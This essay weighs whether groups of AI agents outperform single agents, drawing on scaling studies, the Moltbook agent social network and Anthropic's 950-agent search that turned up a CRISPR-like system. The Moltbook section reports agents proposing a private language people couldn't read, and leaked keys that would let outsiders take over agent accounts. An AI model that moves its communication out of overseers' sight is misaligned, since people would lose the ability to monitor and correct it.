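*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with agents that worked separately, agents under a coordinator, agents that conferred as equals, and a mixture of these. All the systems had the same tools and no extra training. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, agents under a coordinator scored about 80% higher than the single agent. In Plancraft, a test of planning in the game *Minecraft*, each step depends on the one before, and every multi-agent system did between 39% and 70% worse than the single agent.

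The tests were fairly small, with 50 tasks for finance and 100 for Plancraft. Two programming tests had only 20 tasks each, so their results are much less certain. But the pattern is what one would expect, since agents, like networked computers, gain little from dividing work when each step depends on the result of the last. Agents also have to explain things to each other, which takes effort and introduces mistakes.

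The study also found that adding agents helped less, or lowered performance, once a single agent could do nearly half of the tasks. If that holds for newer models, a patchwork of agents has less advantage over a single agent as its members improve, just as human partners became less useful to chess programs.

Other papers broadly agree. *Single-agent LLMs outperform multi-agent systems on multi-hop reasoning* found that, with the same number of tokens to think, one agent did better than several on questions that require finding facts in sequence, such as where a film's director was born. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that earlier rules about how many agents to use came from tests without a user. It examines settings where the user also acts, and concludes that anyone who proposes several agents for such work has to show that they help.

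In all these experiments, engineers decided how many agents to use, what each would do and who would report to whom. The results show when a designed team is worth having, but provide little evidence about whether agents would form a useful team by themselves.

### Moltbook

Moltbook came closer to that experiment. The American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it in January 2026 as a discussion site, similar to USENET, where AI agents posted and people were only supposed to read. It soon had more than a million registered agents. Some posts announced a new religion, and others proposed a private language that people couldn't read. To many observers, the agents seemed to be organising themselves, which would have been evidence for the awakening claim.

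People had a large part in what happened on the site, though it was designed to be populated entirely by agents and *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) describes it that way. Every agent had an owner, who could tell it what to write. The security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind the site's 1.5 million agents. It also found that the site's database was open to anyone, exposing 1.5 million keys that would let an outsider take over the agents' accounts.

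*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to separate the agents' behaviour from their owners'. An agent left to itself checked the site at regular intervals, so it posted at a steady rhythm, and a person who prompted it broke that rhythm. The study traced six of the most famous episodes and found that none began with an agent that was clearly acting by itself. It also found that four accounts had written about a third of all the comments. Timing is indirect evidence, because an owner could have given an agent strange instructions in advance and then left it alone. But such cases would make the agents look more independent than they were.

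Even the agents that acted on their own hardly formed a group. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), by David Holtz, found that more than 93% of comments received no reply and that over a third of messages were exact copies of others. USENET groups sometimes pieced together a solution, but a discussion can't do that when almost nobody answers.

*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) is more optimistic. It calculates that an average of 3.44 steps separated one agent from another, and concludes that information could spread quickly. Its other figures suggest that the traffic was mostly one-way. Each agent had an average of 4.164 links, 1.1% of those possible, so the sample must have contained roughly 380 agents. These fell into 366 "strongly connected components", sets within which a message can travel from any member to any other and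 back. Almost every agent was therefore in a set of its own, and the largest set can have had no more than about thirty members, so information could spread but a reply could seldom get back to the sender.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. The title of a later study, *Form Without Function* (2026), is a fair description of the site. It had posts, votes and communities, but the agents had no common task at which they could together outperform the best of them. However, this evidence comes from one poorly secured site in its first months, and agents with a shared goal or a reason to trade might behave differently.

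### A search through DNA by 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a much more productive group. The company had asked agents running its model Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one agent planned and carried out each task while a second reviewed it, and that the agents opened new tasks as they went. They ran for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

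*Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, an article on the Czech site SMARTmania, describes how AI agents found a pattern of repeated DNA that their instructions hadn't mentioned. A supervising agent sent another to check the stretch beside an unusual enzyme gene in a virus that infects bacteria. That agent read the raw sequence as text and noticed the repeats. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's biologists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of short RNA molecules, but nobody yet knows what the system does or whether its enzyme is active.

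This is the best example so far of a network of agents doing something useful that nobody had specifically requested. But the unplanned part was small. People chose the goal and the database and designed the pairs of workers and reviewers, while the agents decided only which leads to follow.

It is also unclear whether the search needed a group. All the agents were copies of one model, so no agent had knowledge that the others lacked. The search used 215.6 million tokens, which would have taken one agent about 25 days at 100 tokens a second. A single agent might have become confused long before then, but a series of fresh agents working one after another could have avoided that. Anthropic hasn't reported a comparison with a single agent.

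Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the company's scientists gave the agents only high-level direction. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how independent the agents were. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre's team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had found the repeats more than a year earlier. They hadn't published this, but they had used Claude regularly for three years and shared drafts and data with it. Anthropic answered that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them.

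Mestre accepts that he can't show Anthropic took his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it is more plausible that experts had a larger role in guiding the search than the company's wording suggests. He told a Turkish news agency that the brief was narrow and that specialists had already prepared the data, according to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026). The scientists also gave the agents five example enzymes to start from, and they haven't published the exact instructions. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks agents are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Hanson said almost the same about self-improving software in 1996.

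The three possible explanations have different consequences for the collective claim. If Anthropic is right, a large team of agents made a discovery from public data with little help. If experts steered the search, the successful group included both people and agents, and the people made many of the decisions. If Mestre's notes somehow reached the model, the network passed existing knowledge to those who lacked it, as USENET did for system administrators. The published evidence is not enough to tell which of the first two is correct, and nobody has produced direct evidence for the third.

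On any of these accounts, a few people had already found the repeats without a thousand agents. The agents clearly added speed, since they did in a day what Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* says would take an expert weeks or even months.
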